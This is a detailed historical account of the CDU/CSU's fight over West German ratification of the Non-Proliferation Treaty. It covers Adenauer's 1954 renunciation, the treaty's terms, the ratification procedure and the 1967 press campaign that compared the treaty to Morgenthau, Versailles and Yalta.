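# The CDU/CSU and the Non-Proliferation Treaty: the fight over West German ratification, 1966–1974

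## West Germany, its parties and the treaty they had to decide on

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, allows states that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 to keep their weapons and requires all other members to do without them. West Germany (formally the Federal Republic of Germany) signed on 28 November 1969 but did not complete ratification until 1975. Slow negotiations over inspections caused part of the delay, and much of the rest came from the Christian Democratic Union (CDU) and its Bavarian sister party, the Christian Social Union (CSU). The two had led every West German government up to 1969, and they fought over the treaty first inside the cabinet and then in opposition.

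The West German government in Bonn was not building a nuclear bomb in these years. An earlier promise to the Western allies had left that option partly open, and the treaty would close it.

### The promise of 1954

In the autumn of 1954 Konrad Adenauer, the CDU chancellor from 1949 to 1963, needed Western consent to end the occupation, rearm and join NATO. In return, the Western powers wanted West Germany to renounce nuclear weapons. Adenauer declared at a nine-state conference in London that the Federal Republic "undertakes not to manufacture in its territory" atomic, chemical or biological weapons. The declaration became an annex to a protocol of 23 October 1954, reprinted by German History in Documents and Images as *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954).

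The promise covered parts and materials designed for a weapon as well as the weapon itself, and it came with inspection by the treaty's own agency, though it exempted equipment for civilian use and research. But Bonn had given up only production on West German soil, as Schrafstetter points out in *The Long Shadow of the Past*. It could still acquire nuclear weapons from someone else or build one jointly with another country outside Germany. Summaries often miss this. The introduction that German History in Documents and Images prints above the protocol describes a renunciation of "development, production, and use", but the protocol covers only manufacture.

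Only West European states received the promise. The treaty record in UK Parliament's *Protocol No.III on the Control of Armaments* lists France, Britain, Italy and the Benelux countries among the parties. The Soviet Union was not a party, so it could claim nothing under the protocol.

The promise was harder to change than the rest of the package. According to Hansard (1961), the record of the British parliament, Edward Heath told MPs that a two-thirds vote of the West European treaty council could relax the limits on West German arms production if NATO's supreme commander recommended it. The council had already done so four times. That procedure did not cover atomic, biological or chemical weapons. A West German government that wanted to make them would have had to either persuade its partners to rewrite the protocol or argue that the promise had lapsed.

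### What Adenauer wanted to keep open

Adenauer sometimes argued that West Germany's nuclear renunciation could lapse. Historians have disagreed for decades about how seriously he meant this. One school holds that he reluctantly accepted the renunciation as a condition of joining the West. Another, whose best-known member is the American historian Marc Trachtenberg, holds that he was quietly working towards a sovereign nuclear force. *Adenauer und die Kernwaffen* (Geppert and Löttel, 2025) re-examines the question using unpublished records of his conversations and of the cabinet's defence committee, and its findings do not fully support either school.

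Geppert and Löttel examine Adenauer's use of *clausula rebus sic stantibus*, the doctrine that a treaty may cease to bind when circumstances change fundamentally. In memoirs published in 1966, Adenauer wrote that the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had walked up to him in London and said, loudly enough for everyone to hear, that the renunciation was subject to this doctrine. They doubt the scene. The American conference record does not contain it, and Adenauer's interpreter remembered a different exchange. Adenauer attributed the phrase to Dulles only after Dulles had died in 1959, and in 1961 he told the defence committee that Dulles had made the remark in private. He was also writing his memoirs during the NPT controversy, when it suited him to show that he had never signed anything permanent.

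When Adenauer renounced making nuclear weapons in West Germany in 1954, he mentioned no reservation to parliament or to his party's executive. He first raised one in cabinet in July 1956, after reports that Washington planned to cut its conventional forces and rely more heavily on nuclear weapons. In October 1956 he told ministers that the Federal Republic should gain the ability to make nuclear weapons itself, as fast as possible, through Euratom, the European atomic community then under negotiation. According to a defence ministry extract from the cabinet minutes of that December, he went further and called for production in West Germany. The chancellery later asked everyone who held the minutes to exchange that page, and the official version does not contain the remark.

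France and West Germany signed an agreement on "new weapons" in January 1957, and Italy joined the project that November. The work focused mainly on delivery systems, with a possible nuclear component. Franz Josef Strauss of the CSU, then defence minister, was the driving force. By Strauss's account, Adenauer told him to go ahead but said he would deny knowing about it if there was trouble. Charles de Gaulle ended the cooperation after taking power in 1958. Schwarz had already argued, in an older study also titled *Adenauer und die Kernwaffen*, that the chancellor, not the more conspicuous Strauss, was at the centre of these decisions.

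Yet Geppert and Löttel find no sign that Adenauer ever took concrete steps to revoke the promise of 1954. The papers also contain no serious study of whether a West German weapons programme was feasible, how long it would take, or who would protect the country in the meantime. Geppert and Löttel call his reservation rhetorical and think his deep distrust of his own compatriots may have held him back, though they concede they cannot prove this. He wanted to keep the question open, and in January 1963 he told de Gaulle that Germany wanted no atomic bombs unless world events forced it to.

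According to Schrafstetter, leaving open the possibility of a West German bomb had several uses. It gave West Germany something to bargain with when Moscow talked about German reunification, kept alive a claim to equal rank with Britain and France, and supported the demand for a say in how NATO would fight a nuclear war on German ground. The last concern was practical, because from 1958 the West German army received delivery systems for nuclear warheads that stayed in American custody. So many American weapons were in the country that the American ambassador, George McGhee, called it "actually the third largest nuclear country in the world", as quoted in the National Security Archive's *West German Conservatives Feared Signing NPT Would Leave the Federal Republic “Defenseless”*.

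The National Security Archive's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), an American background paper for the trip to Adenauer's funeral that April, attributed all of Bonn's difficulties with the treaty to an unspoken reluctance to give up access to atomic military power forever without any prospect that Moscow would soften on reunification.

### What the treaty requires

The treaty's full text is in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 1. Juli 1968* (1973), the bill with which the government finally asked parliament for its consent. Most of the argument was about six of the treaty's eleven articles.

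Article I bars the nuclear-weapon states from handing over nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly, and from helping a non-nuclear state to make or acquire them. Article II bars non-nuclear members from receiving such weapons or control over them, from making or otherwise acquiring them, and from seeking help in making them. Both articles also cover explosive devices meant for peaceful purposes such as excavation, because making such a device cannot be distinguished from making a weapon. The meaning of "control" and "indirectly" became one of the longest disputes in Bonn.

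Article III requires each non-nuclear member to accept safeguards, meaning inspection and accounting, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The nuclear-weapon states accept no such duty, and many governments complained about this during the negotiations. President Johnson responded in December 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to the agency, and Britain followed within days. The article also bars members from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state unless the material comes under these safeguards. West Germany, which had a growing reactor industry and needed imported fuel, therefore risked losing supplies if it stayed outside the system.

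States may negotiate their safeguards agreements individually or together. West Germany and its non-nuclear partners in Euratom, which already ran its own inspections, negotiated together and concluded the Verification Agreement of 5 April 1973.

Article IV protects the right of all members to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI requires every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but sets no date or target. In its memorandum to the bill, the government acknowledges that Article VI is an odd fit in a treaty whose working provisions are about not arming, and that it was included because non-nuclear states pressed for it.

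Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The member must tell the other members and the UN Security Council what those events are. Twenty-five years after the treaty entered into force, a conference was to decide by majority whether to continue it indefinitely or for a further fixed term. The final text was therefore less absolute than the "for all time" of the American paper, though the right to leave may have offered little comfort to a state that relied on American protection.

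According to the memorandum, the new obligation was wider than the promise of 1954 in three ways. It banned acquiring or gaining control over nuclear weapons as well as producing them, it applied everywhere and not only on West German territory, and the Federal Republic would owe it to every member of the treaty. The Soviet Union would therefore have a legal claim to West Germany's nuclear abstention for the first time, a consequence the memorandum does not state but every deputy could infer.

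### The autumn of 1966 and the two governments that followed

For years West German leaders had reason to think that no such treaty would come soon. Moscow refused to sign anything that left room for the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and mixed crews. Ludwig Erhard, who succeeded Adenauer as chancellor in 1963, had staked his prestige on that fleet. In Schrafstetter's account, the Johnson administration decided as early as December 1964 to abandon the project gradually. Bonn kept hoping for some version of it. In the autumn of 1966, American and Soviet negotiators broke the deadlock in secret talks, which surprised the West German leadership, according to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*. Washington had accepted wording that banned transfers to any recipient whatsoever, which also ruled out handing warheads to a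 jointly owned fleet.

American consultation with West Germany improved once the deal existed. An American chronology in the National Security Archive lists several conversations with West German officials in the last week of January 1967, and on 28 January the new foreign minister told German journalists that Washington had kept Bonn adequately informed. That may well be true of January, but it is a poor description of the previous autumn.

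By then Erhard was no longer chancellor. His coalition of CDU, CSU and the small liberal Free Democratic Party (FDP) had broken up in October 1966. Schrafstetter counts the superpower agreement among the causes of his fall, but the immediate dispute was over the budget, so the treaty can at most have weakened a chancellor already in trouble.

In December 1966 the CDU and CSU formed the Grand Coalition with their main rivals, the Social Democratic Party (SPD), giving the government 447 of the 496 voting seats in the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament. The CDU and CSU were separate parties, with the CSU standing only in Bavaria, but their deputies sat as one parliamentary group. This arrangement gave the CSU more influence than its 49 seats would suggest, because the CDU could not easily do without its sister party, even though the coalition did not need the CSU for a majority.

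The election of 28 September 1969 ended the partnership. The CDU/CSU remained the largest group with 242 seats, but the SPD and FDP together had 254, twelve more, and formed a government without it. After the election of November 1972 the same coalition held 271 seats, and with this safer majority it introduced the ratification bill.

Several of the people involved changed jobs between confrontations and lost the means their old jobs had given them to stop the treaty.

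Adenauer left office in 1963 but remained active in the CDU until his death in April 1967. Strauss, chairman of the CSU, was finance minister in the Grand Coalition and afterwards a leader of the opposition. Kurt Georg Kiesinger of the CDU, previously premier of the state of Baden-Württemberg, was the Grand Coalition's chancellor. He never approved the treaty. Willy Brandt, the SPD chairman and former mayor of West Berlin, was Kiesinger's foreign minister and succeeded him as chancellor in 1969.

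Gerhard Schröder of the CDU (no relation to the later SPD chancellor) had been foreign minister under Adenauer and Erhard, then defence minister under Kiesinger. After 1969 he chaired the Bundestag's foreign affairs committee. Karl Carstens, a lawyer and senior official, ran Kiesinger's chancellery in 1968 and 1969, entered the Bundestag in 1972 and became chairman of the CDU/CSU parliamentary group in 1973. Alois Mertes worked on disarmament in the foreign ministry, among a circle of officials who wanted to keep West Germany out of the treaty, and won a Bundestag seat for the CDU in 1972. Kurt Birrenbach, a CDU deputy since 1957, came from the management of the Thyssen steel group and had close contacts in Washington.

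Most of the politicians involved seem to have disliked the NPT and ruled out a German bomb. They disagreed over the consequences of refusing the treaty, so neither they nor their parties divide neatly into supporters and opponents. An American diplomat reported in November 1967 that he could not find one supporter of the treaty among the fifty or sixty top politicians and officials in Bonn. Many of those who wanted to sign thought the country had no real choice. On the other side, Schröder told his American counterpart in February 1969 that national production of nuclear weapons, or a national right to decide on their use, was not at issue at all. The Wilson Center quotes both remarks, which make the dispute look narrower than the public rhetoric suggested.

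### From a cabinet decision to a binding treaty

Political scientists call a person, party or institution a veto player if a policy cannot change without its agreement. Someone who can delay a decision or make it embarrassing is not a veto player if the others can still go ahead.

Under Article IX, the NPT needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other signatories, and it entered into force on 5 March 1970 without the Federal Republic. People in Bonn could block West German membership, which required a seven-step procedure, but not the treaty itself.

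1. The cabinet decides to sign. The chancellor sets the broad lines of policy, so a chancellor who will not put the question to a decision is a veto player. So is any coalition party that the government needs for its survival. In the Grand Coalition both the CDU and the SPD fitted that description, and the CSU did so to the extent that the CDU would not risk a break with it.

2. Diplomats sign on the government's behalf, in this case in London, Moscow and Washington. Signature states an intention to join. It requires no vote in parliament, which left an opposition party free to protest but without any formal means of prevention. A government may attach statements of its own understanding, and Brandt's did.

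3. The government drafts a consent law. Article 59(2) of the Basic Law, the West German constitution, demands a federal law for treaties that regulate the country's political relations, and the Deutscher Bundestag's print of the bill invokes it on exactly that ground. The Basic Law sets no deadline for this step. Almost four years passed between the signature and 10 September 1973, when Brandt sent the bill to the Bundestag, so a government that has signed can still let a treaty lie.

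4. The Bundesrat, the chamber in which the state governments sit, gives a first opinion. On 6 July 1973 it declined to commit itself. It complained that the time had been too short to judge the long and complicated Verification Agreement, asked for assurance that German industry would not lose ground to competitors in nuclear-weapon states, and reserved its final view. The government replied that the agreements already met these concerns. An opinion at this stage binds nobody.

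5. The Bundestag debates the bill, refers it to its committees and votes. Deputies accept or reject a treaty as a whole, since they cannot amend a text agreed with other states. Committees can call witnesses, ask for documents and take their time, but the governing parties have a majority there as well. A simple majority of the votes cast decides. The coalition parties are veto players here if they can defeat the bill by withholding their votes. An opposition becomes one only if enough of the coalition's own deputies desert.

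6. The bill returns to the Bundesrat. States governed by the CDU and CSU held 21 of its 41 votes in 1973, which looks like a veto. Whether it was one depended on the type of law. For some laws the Basic Law requires the Bundesrat's consent. For the others it can only object, and the Bundestag can override the objection. The government had drafted the NPT bill as a law of the second kind: its opening formula names the Bundestag alone.

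7. The federal president signs and promulgates the law, and the government deposits an instrument of ratification with the American, British and Soviet governments. For a latecomer the treaty takes effect on the day of deposit, not on the day of the vote. Until then the country is not bound, whatever parliament has decided.

The Federal Constitutional Court could stop ratification from outside this sequence if it found that the consent law breached the constitution. A state government or one third of the Bundestag's members could ask it to examine the law. Bavaria, governed by the CSU, brought such a case against the treaty on relations with East Germany in 1973 and lost.

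In July 1968 the European Commission, which was responsible for Euratom, told the West German foreign minister that Euratom's non-nuclear member states should delay ratification, or at least depositing their instruments of ratification, until Euratom had a satisfactory agreement with the IAEA. They should then deposit their instruments together. West German ratification therefore had to wait until Euratom and the IAEA reached an agreement, and then until the last of the other non-nuclear member states was ready.

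## February 1967: Adenauer, Strauss and the public campaign against the draft

In January 1967 American officials expected to present a complete draft of the treaty when the Geneva disarmament conference reopened on 21 February, but they needed eleven months longer. Küntzel (2014), in *Bonn und die Bombe*, attributes the delay largely to resistance from Bonn, where politicians, diplomats and newspapers attacked the treaty, in his view, more vehemently than in any other country.

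The reassuring part of the American-Soviet bargain was secret. On 18 January William Foster, the chief American negotiator, explained the draft to the West German ambassador in Washington. *Akten zur Auswärtigen Politik der Bundesrepublik Deutschland 1967* (1998), the Institut für Zeitgeschichte's edition of foreign ministry files, summarises the ambassador's report. Foster said that the treaty would forbid only the transfer of warheads and of physical control over them, and that "control" meant the decision to fire. NATO members could go on discussing targets together and could mount warheads on their delivery systems. The treaty would allow a future European political union to own nuclear weapons, and it would not restrict West German civil research or industry. Moscow would tolerate all this but could not be expected to say so publicly, and Foster thought that the less anyone said about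 the European case, the better.

The ambassador concluded that much of the deal depended on tacit understandings. The West German public was therefore about to debate the prohibitions without knowing the exceptions to them. Officials who knew the exceptions had only Washington's assurance that Moscow accepted them.

### The first attacks

The row began among specialists at the end of January, when about sixty defence experts and politicians met in Munich for the Wehrkunde conference. Two American strategists, Thomas Schelling and Hans Speier, tried to play the treaty down. According to a report in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ) that Küntzel quotes, the other participants kept returning to it with analysis, scorn and protest. Swidbert Schnippenkötter, the ambassador responsible for disarmament, condemned the superpowers for trying to take nuclear protection away from the states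 that felt they needed it most.

Wilhelm Grewe, the ambassador to NATO, argued that a country's political rank and its scientific and technical development depended on having nuclear weapons. On 10 February he published an article in the weekly *Die Zeit* titled "Der Atomclub wird geschlossen" (the atomic club is closing).

Both men worked for Brandt, the foreign minister, who was trying to keep open the option of signing while he bargained over the terms. Brandt shared many of their objections. Hoeres (2010), in *Außenpolitik, Öffentlichkeit, öffentliche Meinung*, lists four West German demands that Brandt himself raised, sometimes in veiled terms: a European nuclear option, unhindered civil nuclear development, protection against nuclear blackmail, and disarmament by the nuclear powers. Brandt treated these as points to negotiate, but Grewe's argument about rank left less room for negotiation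 because no amendment could give a non-nuclear state the standing of a nuclear one.

Brandt could not count on firm support from his own party either. Helmut Schmidt, who led the SPD deputies in the Bundestag, told the Munich meeting that West Germany could sign if the other countries without nuclear weapons also thought it advisable. The FAZ called this a large "if". According to Hoeres, Herbert Wehner, another leading Social Democrat, sometimes complained about discrimination in terms close to Strauss's.

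### Where the phrases came from

Adenauer, aged 91, joined in during his last journey abroad. On 16 February he told an audience at the Ateneo, a cultural society in Madrid, that the treaty would let the nuclear states rule the whole world and its economy. At a press conference the next day he called it a new Morgenthau Plan ("neuer Morgenthau-Plan") in an infinitely improved edition, then corrected himself and said a fiendish one ("verteufelter Auflage"). The better-known phrase, "Morgenthau-Plan im Quadrat" (Morgenthau Plan squared), comes from his interview in the news magazine *Der Spiegel* of 27 February.

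Hoeres traces the comparison to the conservative columnist Hans-Georg von Studnitz, who had published "Morgenthaus Geist?" (Morgenthau's spirit?) in *Welt am Sonntag* on 12 February. Henry Morgenthau's death six days earlier had brought his name back into the news.

Strauss made his remark at a reception for the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, in the Palais Schaumburg, the chancellor's official seat: "Das ist ein neues Versailles, und zwar eines von kosmischen Ausmaßen" (this is a new Versailles, and one of cosmic dimensions). Schrafstetter cites a British record of a conversation between Wilson and Kiesinger on 16 February, so the reception probably took place around that date. *Der Spiegel* printed the sentence in the same issue of 27 February and put "Ein neues Versailles?" on its cover. Strauss had already warned of a kind of "militärisches Versailles" (military Versailles) on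 27 August 1965, in an article on the Geneva negotiations in the *Rheinischer Merkur*, a conservative Catholic weekly.

The *Spiegel* issue is the earliest printed source that Hoeres gives for both famous wordings, but there may be an earlier one. Küntzel quotes both in a passage that cites only one newspaper, *Die Welt* of 20 February. That citation follows a remark by an industrialist, however, and may apply only to that remark.

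The variant "worse than the Morgenthau plan" is harder to trace. Schrafstetter quotes it without naming a speaker. Her note attributes the "squared" version to Adenauer, then cites *Welt am Sonntag* of 12 February and a page in Küntzel that has only "squared". That issue of the newspaper carried Studnitz's column and came out five days before Adenauer's press conference. The variant could come from that issue or be a loose rendering of "squared". These references do not establish that Adenauer ever used it.

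Kiesinger spoke on 27 February in the Beethovenhalle in Bonn, at a meeting of the Verein der Union-Presse, an association of newspapers close to the CDU/CSU. He described a form of "atomares Komplizentum" (atomic complicity) that forced the United States and the Soviet Union together, and he complained that Bonn and Washington now talked only about their disputes. His main grievance was that Washington had presented Bonn with accomplished facts, and he said he would insist on full consultation in future. This phrase, too, came from a journalist. Adelbert Weinstein, the FAZ's military correspondent, had written of "atomare Komplizenschaft" in January 1962.

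Two days before the speech, *Die Welt* had reported Kiesinger's complaint that no other country was discussing the treaty so excitedly, a criticism that expressly included Adenauer. Adenauer protested in a letter of 27 February, calling the government's attitude limp and threatening to criticise Kiesinger in return. Strauss had already warned the chancellor in a private letter that he would fight the treaty in public if necessary. Hoeres thinks the speech makes sense only as an answer to this pressure at home, because Brandt had just held detailed talks in Washington and the two governments had agreed to set up a joint group of experts. Competition also came from the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD), which opposed the treaty outright and had won 7.9 per cent in Hesse and 7.4 per cent in Bavaria the previous autumn.

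### The newspapers

The newspapers that opposed the draft most loudly belonged to Axel Springer, the country's most powerful publisher. *Der Spiegel* reported that he had personally promised Strauss his support that February. Springer also had his own political aim, German reunification, and told the American ambassador that he saw a European nuclear force as a step towards it.

Axel Springer's mass-circulation tabloid *Bild* ran the headlines "Bonn ist nicht mehr die Stimme Amerikas" (Bonn is no longer the voice of America) on 10 February, "Wir wollen kein Volk von Bettlern werden!" (we do not want to become a nation of beggars) on 13 February and "Sie befehlen und wir…" (they give the orders and we…) on 20 February. The last article claimed that the treaty allowed the nuclear powers everything and the others nothing.

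The excitement had begun to fade by then. On 17 February, with Strauss absent, the government agreed to accept the treaty in principle and press for changes. Two days later *Bild am Sonntag* published a partial draft under the headline "Das Diktat der Atomgiganten" (the diktat of the atomic giants) and asked whether the treaty was meant to put German industry in chains. The published text lacked Article III, on inspections, which mattered most to industry. But its other terms alarmed critics of the treaty, above all the ban on any share in nuclear weapons and the unlimited duration. Other newspapers reprinted the draft, and politicians resumed their criticism. Friedrich Zimmermann of the CSU, who chaired the Bundestag's defence committee, said the treaty would also rule out a missile defence system.

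Sebastian Haffner, a journalist who opposed the campaign, wrote in the magazine *Stern* on 5 March that it reminded him of campaigns under Goebbels, in which a few voices introduced a theme and the whole orchestra then took it up. The headlines fit this pattern, but the suggestion of central direction goes too far. Hoeres, who used the publisher's archive, finds that Springer did not dictate the line of all his papers. Springer's columnist William Schlamm opposed the treaty but still called Adenauer's comparison with Morgenthau a poisonous metaphor. Some unease about the treaty also reached well beyond Springer's readers. Bruno Dechamps of the FAZ, which took a moderate line on the treaty, wrote that it would make the gulf in power between nuclear and non-nuclear states permanent, but he also warned against German nuclear ambitions in the same article.

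In March 1967 the polling institute Allensbach found 15 per cent of West Germans flatly against signing, 16 per cent in favour without conditions, and 39 per cent in favour only if German industry suffered no harm. The campaign had not produced a majority for refusal. The large share who made their support conditional fits the newspapers' emphasis on industry, but without an earlier poll on the same question it is impossible to tell whether the papers created that worry or appealed to one that already existed.

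### Morgenthau, Versailles and Yalta

The campaign's historical references need some explaining, because each accused the treaty of something different.

The Morgenthau Plan was a 1944 proposal by the American treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, to dismantle Germany's heavy industry and turn the country largely into farmland. The United States never carried it out, but Nazi propaganda had made it famous in Germany, so comparing the treaty to it implied that the treaty would bring economic ruin.

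Adenauer told his Madrid audience that in about ten years nuclear power would produce electricity at a third of the cost of coal or oil, and that states able to hold others back from it would therefore control those countries' economies. Fritz Berg, the president of the Federation of German Industries, went further. He said that unless the treaty changed, one could work out when West Germany would sink to the level of an agrarian state.

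The campaign drew on a real concern. The planned inspections were one-sided, and West German companies feared industrial espionage and interrupted fuel supplies. Both major parties regarded nuclear power as a decisive technology of the future. The draft would have subjected the nuclear industry to inspection, but it did not prohibit power reactors or civil research.

The nuclear industry was much calmer than its defenders. The industry's association, the Deutsches Atomforum, issued its first critical statement only on 27 February, and only at the urgent request of Gerhard Stoltenberg, the CDU science minister. The trade journal *atomwirtschaft* complained of hysteria and wrote that West Germany should welcome any step that made the spread of nuclear weapons harder. Küntzel notes that the companies depended on good relations with the United States, which gave them a reason to keep quiet. Even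 so, the fact that the industry had to be asked to object makes it hard to believe that the treaty was a second Morgenthau Plan.

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 took territory from Germany, imposed reparations and limited its army to 100,000 men. The victors settled the terms among themselves and gave the German delegation almost no chance to negotiate, so Germans across the political spectrum called it a *Diktat*. By comparing the Non-Proliferation Treaty to Versailles, Strauss was accusing the superpowers of imposing permanent inferiority on Germany.

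This comparison had more to support it. The treaty divided states into two classes, and the draft of February 1967 set no end to the division. West Germany was not a member of the United Nations and had no seat at the Geneva conference. Hans Ulrich Kempski of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* described its delegation there sitting at the side table, a scene that Hoeres thinks would have reminded readers of 1919. The Soviet Union also claimed a right to intervene against West Germany under Articles 53 and 107 of the United Nations Charter, which allow action against the enemy states of the Second World War. During a visit to London, a Soviet leader said that West Germany would have to sign whether it liked it or not. Hoeres attributes the remark to the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, and Schrafstetter to the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. Kiesinger answered on 11 February that only West Germany's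 own judgement and conscience could make it sign.

On 19 January Grewe reported a conversation with Manlio Brosio, NATO's Italian secretary general. According to the Institut für Zeitgeschichte's summary, Brosio said the treaty would for the first time formally place West Germany and Italy in a different category from the established nuclear powers, perhaps because they had lost the war.

The non-nuclear states also included Sweden, Switzerland and India, which had not lost the war. Adenauer acknowledged this at his press conference, saying that the new plan was aimed at a whole number of countries and no longer at Germany alone. The treaty did not take territory, demand reparations or restrict conventional forces. West Germany could also bargain, unlike the German delegation of 1919. Its position was weaker politically because, as Schrafstetter shows, foreign governments and newspapers regarded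 it as the one non-nuclear state that had to join because of its past. Refusing the treaty would therefore have done more political damage to Bonn than to Stockholm, although both would have had the same duties under it.

The comparison with Versailles could also serve as a threat. In an August 1965 article, Strauss had warned that continued nuclear discrimination might produce a new kind of Führer who would promise Germany nuclear weapons and get them. Some American and British officials had taken that reasoning seriously while the Multilateral Force was under discussion.

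At the Yalta conference in February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin discussed the occupation of Germany and the future of Eastern Europe. For many Europeans, "Yalta" came to mean great powers dividing the continent without consulting its inhabitants. Schrafstetter says that comparing the treaty to Yalta began in France and became common in West Germany, though the example she cites dates from February 1969. Kiesinger made much the same accusation in February 1967 when he used the word "complicity". Older listeners may also have thought of the Potsdam conference of summer 1945, which Adenauer had once defined as the victors agreeing among themselves at Germany's expense.

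The accusation was largely fair on procedure. The Americans had negotiated the central articles in secret with the Soviet Union, and the understandings that Foster described in January were mostly between the two superpowers. President Johnson had asked in October 1966 what the Germans would think, and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, replied that they would grumble.

It was weaker on substance. The treaty assigned no territory and bound only the states that joined it. Schrafstetter argues, however, that the treaty implicitly accepted the existing order in central Europe. West German governments had long maintained that disarmament should advance only alongside progress towards reunification, and under the treaty they would give up an important bargaining counter without any such progress. This was a serious objection that a neutral state such as Sweden had no reason to share.

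### The same words in 1963

Critics in Bonn had already used most of this vocabulary against the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had negotiated that treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not allow inspectors into West German factories, and West Germany was not testing nuclear weapons. Yet the critics spoke of another *Diktat*, of Versailles and of a return to Yalta. Strauss compared the treaty with the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and Heinrich von Brentano, a former CDU foreign minister, complained of American appeasement.

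Part of their anger concerned East Germany. The test ban was open to every state, so East Germany could sign it, and Bonn feared that this would amount to recognition. London and Washington declared that it would not, and after weeks of consultation Adenauer's government signed. Since neither ally intended to recognise East Germany, Schrafstetter thinks the protest was equally about nuclear inferiority.

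In March 1963 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to President Kennedy that if the Germans voluntarily signed such agreements alongside many other states, no future nationalist leader could present the restrictions of 1954 as another Versailles. But members of the West German government were soon making the comparison with Versailles themselves.

These critics used the same names against two very different treaties, which suggests that the comparisons had little to do with the terms of either. The treaties were alike in that Washington had reached agreement with Moscow before asking Bonn.

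### Calls for a sober argument

Rudolf Augstein, the publisher of *Der Spiegel*, attacked the campaign in the same issue that spread its slogans. Other liberal newspapers argued that a country with two world wars on its conscience should not lead international opposition to the treaty. At a press conference in Berlin on 9 March, Brandt said more bluntly that people abroad could not understand how some politicians had been so precise about a treaty when they had not the faintest idea of its contents. The criticism was fair in Adenauer's case, since he had given his verdict in Madrid before *Bild am Sonntag* published even part of the draft.

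West Germany's promise of 1954 ruled out making nuclear weapons but not acquiring them. An editorial note of 8 March introducing Huemer and Waterkamp (1967), in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*, a supplement from the federal agency for civic education, said that the country had already renounced both, and that the West German debate therefore centred on technical progress. This further mistake went largely unnoticed. Readers who accepted the note's explanation would not have realised that the treaty was about to remove a military option, that of acquiring nuclear weapons.

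The journalist Reinhard Appel made the most considered plea for moderation, but only on 8 August 1968, after the treaty had opened for signature. Writing in the SPD newspaper *Vorwärts*, he told the CDU to stop behaving as if West Germany could conduct world-power politics, and told the SPD not to "try so hard to wear the hair shirt of the nation". According to Schrafstetter's summary, he concluded that West Germany, because of its past, could not stand aside like France or India and should use constructive criticism to seek a fairer treaty. Appel thus accepted that Germany was a special case, an idea Strauss and Adenauer found intolerable, but still thought it had a right to object.

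There was little street protest to counter the campaign. The peace movement had drawn large crowds against nuclear weapons in the late 1950s, but by 1967 it was occupied with Vietnam, and the treaty played a minor part at its Easter marches.

### The reaction abroad and the damage to Bonn's case

Kiesinger's speech infuriated Johnson, who told John McCloy, his special envoy to Bonn, that he would be a millionaire if he had a dollar for every consultation with the Germans. Secretary of State Dean Rusk was calmer. He blamed the uproar on emotion and the West German press, and advised against inviting Kiesinger to Washington at once because it would look like a summons. American diplomats mostly attributed the speech to quarrels inside the CDU/CSU. In Bonn, a deputy government spokesman tried to pass off the word "complicity" as a joke, and Kiesinger softened the remark in a talk with Ambassador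 McGhee. McGhee considered these weeks a low point in relations between the two countries.

Abroad, the campaign aroused the suspicion its leaders most resented, that Bonn's reluctance concealed military ambitions. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported from Geneva that some observers suspected this, while the kinder ones spoke of inferiority complexes and provincialism. *The Times* of London called the worries about industry largely camouflage and wrote that some Germans really wanted to keep the nuclear option to trade for reunification. France showed no sympathy, although it too criticized the treaty.

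Schrafstetter judges that the rhetoric weakened legitimate objections that West Germany shared with many other non-nuclear states. The objections she names concerned restrictions on civil nuclear programmes, the lack of security guarantees, the treaty's duration and the possibility of a European deterrent.

Most of the objections on that list were also raised outside West Germany. Brazil opposed limits on civil nuclear development and wanted easier withdrawal, and both Brazil and India criticised the lack of effective guarantees. In the supplement of 8 March, the Austrian writer Oskar Huemer made the security argument for small neutral states. Drawing on the Swiss strategist Gustav Däniker, he argued that a conventional army cannot deter an opponent with nuclear weapons, so states without them had to ask whether it was responsible to remain without them. As an argument for neutral states,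 this could not be dismissed as German nationalism. The European deterrent, however, was not a shared concern. Küntzel shows that Bonn could expect no help on it from non-European states, and that the Netherlands, a neighbour and Euratom partner, rejected the idea because it might increase German influence over nuclear weapons.

The best evidence for Schrafstetter's judgement is the behaviour of the treaty's other critics. In February 1967 the West German government was consulting Brazil in detail and had contacts with India and Japan. Its diplomats encouraged foreign officials whose objections suited Bonn to state them more clearly. This worked only as long as the objections did not appear to come from Bonn. According to a FAZ report of 27 February that Küntzel cites, non-nuclear states drew back from cooperation and began to distance themselves from Bonn when they criticised the treaty.

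The uproar may have helped Bonn in its dealings with Washington. Kiesinger said on the day of his "complicity" speech that the campaign had been too loud but had strengthened his negotiating position, and Stoltenberg told the Bundestag in April that such sharp public argument had been useful. Both had reason to present an embarrassing episode as a success. Günter Diehl, the former head of the government's press office, told Küntzel in 1990 that the chancellor had welcomed some resistance because he could then tell the nuclear powers that the treaty would find no broad majority unless they made concessions. Hoeres also believes that public pressure made West German negotiators pursue changes more energetically, though he adds that the polemics increased foreign pressure on Bonn to sign.

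Bonn made some early gains. During Brandt's visit in February, Foster promised Bonn a written American interpretation of the treaty, which would also be made known to Moscow, and on 23 March the Geneva conference adjourned at American request. The campaign was only partly responsible for the adjournment. The European Commission of Euratom had objected to the inspection article for its own reasons, and NATO had refused, at West German and Italian urging, to give the Americans a mandate to present a draft. The *New York Times* reported that refusal on 9 February, a week before Adenauer spoke in Madrid.

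By early March Kiesinger had written to Adenauer asking for restraint and was trying to calm Strauss in person. The public attacks subsided, and the treaty's opponents turned to the negotiations with Washington and to the cabinet.

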